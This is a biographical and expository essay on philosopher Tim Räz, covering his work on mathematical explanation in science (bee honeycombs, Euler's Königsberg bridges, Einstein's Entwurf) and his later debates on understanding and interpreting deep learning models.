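# Tim Räz: from the philosophy of mathematics to the philosophy of machine learning

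## The Lausanne doctorate and the early papers on mathematics in science

Tim Räz is a philosopher of science at the University of Bern. Since about 2020, Räz has written mainly about what it takes to understand machine learning systems and whether they treat people fairly. The university's staff page, *Dr. Tim Räz*, lists Räz as a postdoctoral research fellow in a project on interpretability. Räz's earlier work was on the applicability of mathematics, the philosophical problem of how and why mathematics is useful for describing and explaining the physical world. Räz approached this problem almost entirely through case studies, such as the cells of a honeycomb and the notebook in which Einstein looked for a theory of gravitation.

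Räz earned a doctorate at the University of Lausanne with *On the applicability of mathematics* (2013), a 247-page thesis directed by Michael Esfeld. The first part contains four short case studies, and the second contains a long one on the origins of general relativity. Most of Räz's journal papers from the next five years correspond to chapters of the thesis. There is little public record of the posts Räz held between Lausanne and Bern. The University of Konstanz in Germany lists a 2015 paper by Räz in its bibliography, and in a paper on honeycombs Räz thanks Thomas Müller's research colloquium there and two funders, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. This suggests that Räz held a position at Konstanz in the middle of the decade, though its title and length are unknown. The change of subject is easier to date, because the first entries on machine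 learning in PhilSci Archive's list of papers by Räz are from 2020.

### Explaining nature with a theorem

The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the applicability problem its best-known form in 1960. As Ginammi (2016) restates it in *The Applicability of Mathematics and the Indispensability Arguments*, mathematicians often develop concepts with no use in view, yet physicists later find those concepts useful. One part of the problem concerns explanation. Scientists use mathematics to calculate the path of a falling stone, but gravity explains the path. Lange (2013), in *What makes a scientific explanation distinctively mathematical*, asks what sets apart a smaller group of explanations that are mathematical in a stronger sense. A mathematical explanation of a physical fact is one in which a mathematical theorem is essential. It differs from a proof that shows why a theorem holds, because it explains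 something in nature.

The philosopher Alan Baker supplied the example that started much of the recent debate. Some North American cicadas live underground and emerge together every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. Suppose a predator appears every 4 years. Cicadas on a 12-year cycle could meet it at every emergence, while cicadas on a 13-year cycle would meet it only once every 52 years, the lowest common multiple of 4 and 13. Number theory shows that prime cycles in general keep such meetings as rare as possible, which gives cicadas with those cycles an evolutionary advantage.

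In *Mathematical Explanation in Science* (2009), Baker argues that people who believe in unobservable things like electrons, because electrons figure in the best explanations of what we observe, should believe in numbers for the same reason. This is a version of the "indispensability argument" for platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist. It relies on examples from insect biology, and opponents can deny that these are mathematical explanations at all. It therefore matters whether the biology is right, a question Räz took up.

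### The honeycomb

Only three regular polygons can cover a flat surface on their own without gaps: the equilateral triangle, the square and the hexagon. For a cell of area 1, the triangle has a perimeter of about 4.56, the square 4 and the hexagon about 3.72. Neighboring cells share their walls, which halves the material per cell but doesn't change the ratios, so hexagons need about 7 percent less material than squares and 18 percent less than triangles. A circle of the same area has a perimeter of only about 3.54, but circles leave gaps.

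That comparison has been common knowledge since antiquity. The Honeycomb Conjecture makes the far stronger claim that no division of the plane into cells of equal area has less perimeter than the regular hexagonal tiling, even if the cells differ in shape or have curved walls. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. *The Honeycomb Conjecture* (Peterson 1999) reported the result in *Science News* that July, and the proof appeared in a journal in 2001. Baker sketches the proof in *Mathematical Explanation in Biology* (2015). A single cell can enclose the same area as a regular hexagon with less perimeter if it has more sides or bulges outward. But the average number of sides in a tiling cannot exceed six, so a cell with seven sides forces some other cell to have fewer than six, and a cell that bulges outward dents its neighbor. Hales wrote an inequality that penalizes cells for extra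 sides and for bulging, and showed that with these penalties no cell does better than the regular hexagon.

In 2008 the philosophers Aidan Lyon and Mark Colyvan used the theorem to explain why bees build hexagonal cells. Making wax takes energy, so bees that use less wax per unit of storage have an evolutionary advantage. Hexagons minimize the wall needed for cells of a given area, so natural selection should lead to bees that build hexagons. The explanation is short and easy to follow, and philosophers immediately adopted it as a standard case.

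In *On the Application of the Honeycomb Conjecture to the Bee's Honeycomb* (2013), Räz objected that the explanation based on the conjecture is scientifically inadequate, because a real comb is three-dimensional. It has two layers of cells back to back, with the openings facing outward, and three rhombi close off the bottom of each cell where the layers meet. A theorem about the plane does not account for the rhombi, so the explanation is at least incomplete. Räz also suggested, more tentatively, that the right explanation may use a theorem about three-dimensional cells that takes the hexagonal openings as given. The hexagons would then be an assumption of the explanation, and the Honeycomb Conjecture might have no role in it. In *Comment on "The Undeniable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Special Sciences"* (2014), a reply to Colyvan, Räz was blunter and denied that the honeycomb case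 is a scientific explanation at all.

Baker answers the charge of incompleteness, without naming Räz, by treating the closed ends of the cells as a separate though related problem. Baker holds that the fact to explain is why the cells are hexagonal, and that biologists generally accept the wax-saving account as the best available explanation. Räz later conceded part of this, agreeing that if the target is only the cross-section of the comb, the theorem should not be rejected for being two-dimensional. This concession does not resolve the worry about whether the theorem is relevant, which can only be settled by knowing how bees actually build.

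*The Silent Hexagon* (2017) therefore examines the mathematics, physics and biology of comb building, and adds three candidate explanations that philosophers had mostly ignored. The oldest comes from the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth, who asked in 1964 whether the bees' cell has the smallest surface for its volume and depth. It does not, because a bottom made of two hexagons and two rhombi always takes less surface than the bees' three rhombi. The saving is less than 0.35 percent of the area of a cell's opening, and real cells are irregular enough that it may vanish in practice. (Baker gives a figure of 0.035 percent, apparently for the efficiency of the cell as a whole.) Räz sees two ways to read the bees' failure to use the better design. If the extra precision would take more energy than it saves, Fejes Tóth posed the wrong problem. If the bees cannot build that precisely,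 the problem is right but the explanation is incomplete. Nobody knows how to decide between these readings. Fejes Tóth compares two structures that both have hexagonal openings, which is the situation Räz had described in 2013.

In 1994 Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan trapped a double layer of equal soap bubbles between two glass plates. With little liquid in the foam, the bubbles met in the pattern that Fejes Tóth had found. When the physicists added enough liquid, the pattern switched to the one bees use, and it switched back when they removed the liquid. The bees' comb may therefore solve a problem closer to packing round bodies tightly than to dividing space with thin walls, which is the problem everybody had assumed. Bees might be packing themselves or their larvae together to keep in heat, and saving wax only as a second step.

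Biologists disagree about whether wax behaves like a foam. Christian Pirk and colleagues reported in 2004 that bees heat themselves above 40°C and that the wax then flows around their bodies into hexagons. Daniel Bauer and Kaspar Bienefeld filmed European honeybees with thermal cameras and reported in 2013 that the wax was no warmer than 37.8°C and stayed solid while the bees shaped it with their mandibles. The regular combs of Oriental hornets are even harder to explain by flow, because the hornets build them from a cement of gravel, fibers and saliva that melts above 100°C.

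The remaining candidate is David Bergman and Jacob Ishay's 2007 proposal that bees and hornets use sound to adjust their cells. Certain sound waves run across a cell without escaping along it, and their frequency depends on the size of the cross-section. Two neighboring cells of slightly different size give slightly different frequencies, which produce beats, the slow throbbing that a guitarist hears between two strings nearly in tune. An insect could change a wall, listen, and keep the change if the beats slow down. It could also tell regular cells from irregular ones, because some pairs of waves share a single frequency when the cross-section is a regular polygon.

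This bears on a dispute between Baker and the philosopher Christopher Pincock. Pincock suggested in 2012 that the ancient result about regular polygons may be enough for the explanation, since regular shapes might be easier for evolution to "program" into a bee. Baker called that speculation and preferred Hales's theorem, which requires no assumption that bees are limited to regular shapes. Räz replies that if the acoustic account is right, there is a biological reason for the limit, because the insects find the shape by its symmetry, which irregular polygons lack. The relevant comparison is then 3.72 against 4 and 4.56, and the stronger theorem is not needed. A referee objected that Hales's theorem still shows why the best regular shape is good enough. Räz agreed, but took this to be a relation between two pieces of mathematics that does not concern bees.

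The reply to Baker depends on the acoustic hypothesis. Räz ranks it as the most likely of the four but writes that it needs further testing, so the reply does not fully answer Baker's charge of speculation. The same paper also makes a more general argument that does not depend on which account of comb building is correct. Hexagons solve several different optimization problems, so one cannot tell from a hexagonal comb which problem, if any, the bees are solving. Pincock's own example illustrates this. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, but nobody would explain the shape of a molded plastic ball that way. Räz therefore prefers explanations that start from the building process, since researchers can test those by measuring the temperature of wax or recording the sounds in a hive.

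Others have criticized the case on evolutionary grounds. In *Mathematical Explanation and the Biological Optimality Fallacy*, Wakil and Justus (2017) argue that the cicada and honeycomb examples both wrongly assume that selection favored the trait because it was mathematically optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* still lists the honeycomb among the usual examples, and even some opponents of platonism accept it. *Mathematical Explanation Doesn't Require Mathematical Truth* treats the honeycomb as a genuine mathematical explanation, but argues that mathematics can explain without being true of any abstract objects.

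### The bridges of Königsberg

It is hard to see how a fact about abstract objects could explain anything physical. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* presents this difficulty as a conflict between three claims that each look plausible: to explain something is to show what it depends on, pure mathematics explains some physical facts, and physical things do not seem to depend on pure mathematics. Räz's work on Königsberg, which is more constructive than the papers on bees, contains an answer of sorts.

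The Prussian city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that this was impossible. His paper gives three ways to reach this answer. One is to list every possible route, which Euler mentions but drops as too laborious. Seven bridges have 5,040 orderings, and fourteen would have about 87 billion.

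Another approach is to write a walk as a string of letters, one for each area visited. A walk that crosses each of the seven bridges once has eight letters. An area with five bridges must appear three times in the string, and an area with three bridges must appear twice. Königsberg had one area with five bridges and three areas with three bridges, so the string would need nine letters, and no such walk is possible.

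Euler's last method needs even less. Each time walkers pass through an area, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. All four areas in Königsberg had an odd number of bridges, and a walk has only two ends, so no walk could cross every bridge exactly once.

In *Euler's Königsberg* (2018), Räz asks why the later solutions explain more than the first, given that all of them yield the same correct answer. Räz proposes that an explanation is good to the degree that it provides relevant information, and that finding this information takes knowledge of the underlying structure, here a graph (a set of points and the lines that join them). The list of routes shows only that the walk is impossible. The rule about odd numbers identifies the one feature that matters, and it also shows that one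 more bridge between any two of the areas would make the walk possible. Räz suggests two measures of relevant information, computational complexity (how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger) and logical strength. Complexity seems the less reliable guide to explanation, since a quick procedure can give the right answer without showing why it is right.

All of this depends on first choosing the right representation. Euler ignored the distances, the widths of the river and the shapes of the islands, and kept only which area connects to which. In an earlier draft, *Mathematical Explanations in Euler's Königsberg* (2014), Räz says that mathematics contributes to the physical explanation by representing the part of the town's causal structure that matters for the walk. On this reading, the claims conflict much less, because the impossibility of the walk depends on the physical layout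 of the bridges, and the graph describes that layout.

In the draft, Räz uses the case to defend a version of the "Transmission View", on which a mathematical explanation of a physical fact must contain an explanation within mathematics and transmit it to that fact. Baker rejects this requirement and offers the honeycomb as a counterexample. Baker thinks Hales's theorem helps to explain the comb even though its proof, a long series of separate cases and numerical estimates, shows that the theorem is true without showing why. If Räz is right that the theorem does not explain the comb, Baker needs another counterexample.

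In *Eulerian Routing in Practice*, Rizza (2022) finds it more useful to study how Euler constructed his method than to look for an explanation in his paper. Researchers in genetics and operations research later built Euler's method into their own.

### Volterra, structuralism and Einstein's notebook

Räz also published two smaller parts of the thesis. One, based partly on work with Raphael Scholl, is about the mathematician Vito Volterra's predator-prey equations. Räz agrees with Colyvan that such models can explain, but stresses how carefully Volterra had thought about their idealizations, such as treating a number of fish as a continuously varying quantity. In the other, *Say My Name* (2015), Räz objects to Stewart Shapiro's "ante rem structuralism", the view that mathematics describes structures that exist whether or not anything in the world has them. He argues that the structures Shapiro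 assigns to the finite cardinal numbers conflict with how mathematicians work.

The largest case study is about how scientists come to apply a piece of mathematics. It starts from the "inferential conception" that Otávio Bueno and Colyvan published in 2011. On that account, a scientist maps a physical situation onto a mathematical structure, derives consequences within the mathematics, and then interprets them as claims about the situation. This describes a finished application well enough, but it is less helpful for a scientist who does not yet know which mathematics to use or whose first picture of the situation is wrong.

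In *Outline of a dynamical inferential conception of the application of mathematics* (2015), Räz and Tilman Sauer, a historian of physics who works on Einstein, revise the account to cover such cases. Their example is Einstein's collaboration with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1912 and 1913. Einstein wanted equations that relate gravitation to matter and keep their form under a wide range of coordinate changes. Grossmann knew of suitable mathematics, the absolute differential calculus (today's tensor calculus), which others had developed independently of Einstein's problem. Together they published an "Outline", usually known by its German title, *Entwurf*, of a theory that was a forerunner of general relativity.

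The revised conception is "dynamical" because its three steps form a cycle. The thesis calls a scientist's initial picture of the physical situation the "assumed structure", and follows two small cycles in which the results led Einstein to revise it. The mathematics can also change during the process. Räz compares Grossmann's part of the *Entwurf* with its mathematical sources to try to show what fitting an existing mathematical theory to a physical question requires. A single episode supports the scheme, though it is exceptionally well documented. Räz and Sauer claim mainly that the scheme describes this episode naturally and raises new questions about it.

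Mistakes have a regular place in the scheme, and the thesis gives special attention to two. Einstein's Zurich notebook contains two mathematical expressions that could have served as the core of the gravitational equations, the Ricci tensor and what historians now call the November tensor. Einstein considered both and wrongly rejected them. Einstein scholars disagree about why he dropped the November tensor, and Räz wrote a preprint about that disagreement, *Gone Till November* (2015). Einstein returned to both expressions in November 1915, in the weeks before he reached the final equations of general relativity.

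## The move to Bern and the dispute over understanding with deep learning

Räz had moved to Bern by 2020, when the University of Bern's publication list *Räz, Tim* begins. The cogito foundation funded a project on machine learning that lies on the border between computer science and philosophy, according to the University of Bern's *Understanding Deep Learning*. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded another through grant 197504. The University of Bern's project page, *Improving Interpretability. Philosophy of Science Perspectives on Machine Learning*, lists its start as 1 December 2020 and its expected end as 30 November 2024. The staff page that links Räz to this project is undated, so Räz's post since the end of 2024 is uncertain.

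Räz's main collaborator on these questions is Claus Beisbart, a professor of the philosophy of science at Bern who earned doctorates in cosmology and philosophy in Munich, according to an interview in Horizons. Beisbart had earlier argued that a computer simulation can be treated as an argument from assumptions to a result, an idea that reappears in Beisbart's later work on machine learning.

### How a network learns to read digits

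MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a common teaching example in machine learning. Each digit is a gray-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the task is to identify it. In supervised learning, a program receives examples together with the right answers. MNIST's training set provides 60,000 such labeled images. Another 10,000 images form the test set, which the program does not see during training.

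A deep neural network (DNN) is a machine learning model with many layers of adjustable weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function to the next layer. The weights start random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. During training, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the errors. The result is a predictor function, a mapping from every possible image to an answer. Some networks get more than 99 percent of the test images right. Computer scientists say such a network "generalizes", because it succeeds on images it could not have memorized.

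### Salmon's model and the information bottleneck

Räz first tried to make sense of this success in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance* (2020), using the philosopher Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation from the 1970s. On Salmon's view, we explain an event by finding the factors that change its probability. Suppose a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection. Penicillin makes this more likely, unless the bacteria resist it. This divides patients into those who took penicillin against bacteria that respond to it, and everyone else. If no further fact about the patients changes the probability of recovery within either group, the division is a "homogeneous partition". The partition leaves out eye color because it makes no difference to recovery.

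Räz proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic is a summary of data. It is sufficient if it keeps everything in the data that bears on the question, and minimal if it keeps no more than that. For the digits, a minimal sufficient statistic would group two images *x* and *x′* together exactly when P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x′*) for every digit *y*. The thickness of the pen would not affect the grouping where it has no bearing on the digit. The idea is close to Räz's earlier account of Euler's bridges, on which a good explanation provides the relevant information.

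The link to DNNs comes from the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let X be the image, Y the digit, and T a summary of the image inside the network. The method looks for the T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y),

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The first term rewards throwing information away, the second rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the digit, and β sets the balance. When β is very large, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported experiments in 2017 in which DNNs seemed to solve this problem without anyone having set it. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) described the networks as squeezing noisy data through a bottleneck until only the relevant features remained. If that is right, a trained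 DNN comes close to finding the partition that Salmon's theory asks for.

But it may not be right. Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that the squeezing depends on which non-linear function the units use. Networks with the function most common in modern practice generalized well without the squeezing. This does not affect Räz's proof, which concerns Salmon's model and statistics, but the claim that we can learn something about real DNNs from the proof is much less secure.

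It is also unclear how much Salmon's model explains. Räz calls the resulting notion of explanation "sub-causal". A falling barometer is statistically relevant to a storm without causing it, and Salmon later turned to causal explanation. Räz's collaborator Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, calls Salmon's account implausible because its explanations are not arguments.

### Networks inside climate models

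With the philosophers Julie Jebeile and Vincent Lam, Räz also studied how the use of machine learning affects understanding in climate science. Their *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning* (2020) includes a case in which DNNs, trained on the output of simulation modules for convection, replace those modules within a larger climate model. By Beisbart's summary, they judge models by five criteria: intelligibility, accuracy in representing the processes, accuracy in matching the data, consistency with known physics, and whether one can say where the model is valid. They conclude that machine learning differs from standard statistical tools only in degree. DNNs do badly on representing processes, however, because their designers aim only to reproduce the relation between inputs and outputs. In 2023 the three published a further paper, with Mason Majszak,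 on whether machine learning can make this part of climate modeling more objective.

### Sullivan's case for opaque models

A scientist might understand how a model works, or use the model to understand something in the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that the second mostly does not require the first. She holds that understanding with DNNs is limited instead by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to capture.

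Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represent two groups of people, and a coin moves when more than 70 percent of its neighbors are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. People can learn from this without following each coin or knowing which programming language a modern version uses. At first the model lacked evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, and researchers found some limited evidence only years later. Sullivan makes the same point about implementation with a climate model that computes factorials (5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). There are several ways to program the factorial, and a climate scientist can ignore the choice as long as the answers are correct.

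She then compares three DNNs that she takes to be equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from pictures of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can add to their understanding. The "deep patient" network, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested on 78 medical problems, predicts diseases but seems to rely partly on proxies, such as a doctor's earlier decision to order a test. The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures per person, it scored 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. But it partly tracks grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, so it does not support the theory its designers hoped to support, that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation.

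Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, split her view into two claims. The "Positive Thesis", which they do not dispute, is that we can understand phenomena with machine learning models only if the models are suitably linked to the phenomena. The "Negative Thesis" is that we do not need to understand how the models work any better than we currently do. They reject this thesis and point out that the three cases do not support it. I see this as a problem of experimental design, because opacity is the same in all three networks, so comparing them cannot show what difference opacity makes.

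### Three objections

According to Räz and Beisbart, the analogy with the factorial fails because nobody knows the function that a digit-reading DNN is supposed to compute. The factorial has a short rule that gives the answer for every number, but people know the correct digits only for the images they have labeled. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, far too many to label. Researchers don't know the function that the DNN actually computes any better. It is so complex that they sometimes cannot predict how a small change to an image will affect the answer. The DNN's rules also emerge in training, unlike the rules of Schelling's model, which he chose himself.

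Sullivan anticipates part of this objection, and accepts that a box computing factorials would teach very little to someone who did not know what factorials are. She replies that modelers know something general about a DNN because they know how they trained and tested it. That seems too weak to rescue the analogy, since modelers can know how a network learned without knowing what it learned.

Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. They can reveal that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But a saliency map is the gradient of the output at a single image, so it gives only a linear approximation of how the answer would change under tiny changes to that image. The map for a similar-looking image may be quite different, and a general picture of the network could require an enormous number of maps. Some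 maps are also unreliable. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether scrambling a network's weights or training labels changes its maps, and several popular methods failed. So although a map can reveal a fault, a plausible map does not show that the network works properly.

The last objection is about why DNNs generalize at all. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of standard image collections, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures. DNNs still learned the training sets, which they could only do by memorizing them, and they failed on new images. With the true labels, the same kinds of network do well on new images. Traditional theory explains good generalization by limits on what a model can fit, but these networks can apparently fit anything, so something else must explain why they find the real pattern when there is one. Zhang and colleagues wrote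 in 2021 that a full mathematical account was still a challenge.

Räz and Beisbart infer that some DNNs may succeed for the wrong reasons. Their example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described in 2015 how researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying. In the data, patients with asthma died less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern might send home the patients who most need treatment. The researchers found the asthma rule in a simpler model trained on the same data and only suspected that their neural network had learned it too, although Räz and Beisbart present the case as a failure of a DNN. If anything, this discrepancy helps their argument, because the researchers caught the mistake in the model they could understand.

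The example fits less well with the remedy Räz and Beisbart propose. They suggest that a DNN with a proven limit on its errors would probably not be relying on spurious correlations. Such proofs usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. As long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients intensively, the asthma rule will keep predicting well, so a proof of good generalization would not expose it. The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change who gets treated. Knowing which features this particular model uses would help. Räz and Beisbart also mention this kind of knowledge, and it supports their case better than such a proof does.

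### Is it only link uncertainty?

Sullivan could reply that when a model relies on a misleading correlation, the problem is how the model relates to the world, which is what she means by link uncertainty. She makes this point about the deep patient network and its proxies.

Räz and Beisbart reply that the features a network uses, and the way it combines them for any input, are facts about the network itself. They add that the two kinds of ignorance are related, since learning about the model can reduce link uncertainty and vice versa. The pneumonia case supports this, because the researchers could spot the problem only by knowing both a fact about the model, that it counted asthma as a good sign, and a fact about the world, that hospitals treated asthma patients differently.

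This does not show that one must always look inside the model. Sullivan suggests clinical trials and long-term studies as ways to strengthen the link, and a trial could show that a model's advice harms asthma patients without anyone inspecting its weights. A trial could less easily show why the model otherwise predicts so well. The reply is therefore stronger against someone who wants explanations from the model than against someone who wants to know when to trust it.

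The dispute depends on the difference between explanatory and objectual understanding. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case, and it requires getting close to a correct explanation. Objectual understanding is understanding a domain of things and how they are connected, and one can have some of it without an explanation. For example, sorting animals into species helps us understand them before we know why the species differ.

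Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in Sullivan's examples: accurate prediction, accounts of how something could happen, and hints for further research. They accept that all three are valuable but deny that these provide much explanatory understanding. They also doubt that the deep patient network offers even a possible explanation of disease, since it shows only that a single model can predict many diseases. They think the Negative Thesis is plausible but not very interesting if understanding means objectual understanding, and false if it means explanatory understanding.

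Sullivan says that her argument does not depend on a particular theory of understanding, but she also writes that "explaining why helps us to understand why", so it is fair to hold her to the stronger reading. She agrees with Räz and Beisbart that we cannot currently learn from the deep patient network why people fall ill, but they still disagree about what is missing. Sullivan thinks it is outside evidence, and Räz and Beisbart think it is also knowledge of the network.

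### Later work

In a 2025 paper, Beisbart defends the skeptical view on different grounds. Beisbart proposes that to understand why something happened, a scientist needs an explanation that is correct or nearly so, must accept it with good reason, and must be able to reason with it. Beisbart then considers a DNN that forecasts the weather. The forecast can be written as an argument with two premises, one describing today's weather and the other stating that tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way the network computes. The second premise includes no law, cause or mechanism, whereas a traditional weather simulation has the equations of fluid flow among its premises. The network might contain an explanation too, but scientists typically do not know whether it does.

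This argument seems better than the one from 2022 because it does not depend on a general theory of why DNNs generalize. It also deals with an apparent counterexample. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart replies that they had built Newton's second and third laws into the setup, and calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

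Beisbart is also more conciliatory toward the optimists. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a machine learning model of global temperature with and without human influence on the climate, and only the run with human influence reproduced the observed warming. If the model represents the climate accurately, this result is evidence about what causes the warming, and they obtained it by running the model, without examining its internal workings. Beisbart accepts that models can contribute to understanding in this way, as part of a larger investigation. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), Freiesleben, König and colleagues pursue a similar aim by designing interpretability methods from which scientists can learn about the phenomenon as well as the model.

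Beisbart leaves open whether we might reasonably infer that a network had picked up real laws or causes if it succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases. Beisbart does not draw this inference for present-day DNNs because most have a narrow range. The question has become more pressing with today's general-purpose models, whose range is much less narrow than that of a weather network.

Others have looked for ways to gain the missing knowledge of the network. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) agree that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and they recommend looking for the mechanisms inside it. The philosophical debate continues. In a 2026 paper listed in TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications*, Florian Boge and colleagues distinguish scientific understanding from the understanding that individual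 scientists have.

The theory of generalization has also changed. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that the way DNNs generalize is neither unique to them nor especially mysterious. Much simpler models can also fit random labels and still generalize on real data, and Wilson thinks existing mathematics can explain this if a model is flexible but favors simple solutions. Not everyone considers the matter closed, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, still treats generalization as a topic for theoretical explanation. If Wilson is right, the claim that nobody understands why DNNs generalize looks dated. The worry about the pneumonia model would remain, because a model that favors simple solutions can still learn a simple rule that is misleading.

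## What makes a machine learning model interpretable

Räz and Beisbart had argued against Sullivan that scientists need to understand DNNs better than they do. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what it takes to understand a model. Computer scientists discuss this under the name "interpretability", and *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022) surveys what philosophers have said about the term.

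Definitions of interpretability differ. Some computer scientists call a system interpretable if people can understand its operations, others if people can extract relevant knowledge from it about the data. A network can meet the second definition without meeting the first, since someone might learn a useful fact about tumors from it without being able to follow its operations. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues distinguish explaining from interpreting. On their view, we can already explain what a DNN does, for instance by treating it as a network of causes, but the explanation is too complex to follow. Interpreting it means relating it to another explanation that makes it easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this artificial, because computer scientists usually want to understand a model and have no explanation that they want to interpret. They therefore treat "explainable" and "interpretable"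 as the same thing, and suggest defining both through objectual understanding, which can include answers to many kinds of questions besides why-questions.

The survey also discusses the dilemma that a fully accurate explanation of a DNN would be too complicated to use, while any simplified one is partly false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use interpretable models instead. Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanations must be true, but that a simplified model can provide some understanding if its users know where it is wrong. This suggestion is of limited help, because a simplified model that falls well short of a correct explanation could give us only objectual understanding.

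### Functional interpretability

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) starts from models that computer scientists consider easy to understand and asks what makes them so. Most philosophers had started from black boxes such as DNNs.

The paper is about functional interpretability, the degree to which people can grasp the whole predictor function of a trained model. It does not cover how training produced the model, and it covers the model's inner workings only where they help people grasp the function. Functional interpretability is also separate from accuracy, since people can perfectly understand a model that is wrong about the world. Local methods, such as saliency maps, do not provide functional interpretability because they explain single predictions rather than the whole function.

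Räz argues that other kinds of understanding depend on grasping the function a model computes. Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires some idea of how it behaves, and people who want to challenge a model's decision about them must first know what it predicts. The word "grasping" could merely rename the problem of what understanding is, so Räz borrows tests from the philosophy of science that require more than a feeling of understanding. People grasp a function to the extent that they can work out how changes to the input affect the output, or foresee its general behavior without calculating, often with the help of a picture.

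### Four kinds of model

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of an apartment in euros from its floor area A, in square meters, and its distance D from the city center, in kilometers. A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ,

where training sets the weights w and the constant β. For the apartments it might be f(A, D) = 400 + 12A − 50D. An apartment of 50 square meters that is 2 kilometers out would cost 900 euros. With one more square meter it would cost 912, and one kilometer farther out it would cost 850. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can work out every other prediction from these three, because an extra square meter adds 12 euros everywhere. Only linear functions have this property. Their formula is also easy to read, since each weight gives the effect of one input and the effects simply add up.

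A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The training algorithm tries every way of splitting the data in two on a single variable and predicts the average within each part. It keeps the split with the smallest error, repeats the procedure inside the parts, and finally prunes the tree. The result is

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are regions, cᵢ is the prediction for a region, and I is 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. A tree for rents might first ask whether the apartment is within 3 kilometers of the center. If not, it predicts 700 euros. If so, it asks whether the apartment is larger than 60 square meters, and predicts 1,500 euros for larger apartments and 950 for the rest. The apartment from before now costs 950 euros, and one more square meter changes nothing. Someone who tried only small changes would never find out about the other two prices. To grasp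 the tree, one has to see how its questions divide up all possible apartments, and then look up the price in each region.

Räz concludes that people grasp linear functions from the bottom up and trees from the top down, and he describes both as paradigms of interpretability. No obvious mathematical property unites the two families. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or even continuous, and the only functions that belong to both families are constants, which here would predict the same rent for every apartment. Trees also have to stay small, because a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly but becomes too large for anyone to grasp.

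The other two families are more general. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented generalized additive models (GAMs) in the 1980s. A GAM replaces the weights of a linear model with curves:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

The predicted rent might climb steeply up to 40 square meters and then level off. It might fall with distance from the center and rise again near a lake. Going from 50 to 60 square meters still adds the same amount at every distance, so one can plot each curve separately and understand the function from the plots. The algorithm fits one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves converge.

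Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which Jerome Friedman described in 1991, let inputs interact. Their building blocks are bent lines. The function (X − t)₊ is zero up to the value t and then rises in a straight line, and (t − X)₊ is its mirror image. The algorithm keeps adding the pair of terms that most reduces the error, where a new term can be a bent line multiplied by a term already in the model. It then removes the terms that matter least. This gives

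f(X) = β₀ + Σₘ βₘhₘ(X),

where each hₘ is a bent line or a product of several. For the apartments, the result might be

f(A, D) = 600 + 8(A − 30)₊ + 4(A − 30)₊(3 − D)₊.

More than 3 kilometers out, each square meter above 30 adds 8 euros. Right in the center it adds 20. A longer formula of this kind is hard to read, so Friedman regroups the terms by the variables they contain:

f(X) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

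This shows which inputs act alone and which ones interact, and people can plot the parts that involve one or two inputs.

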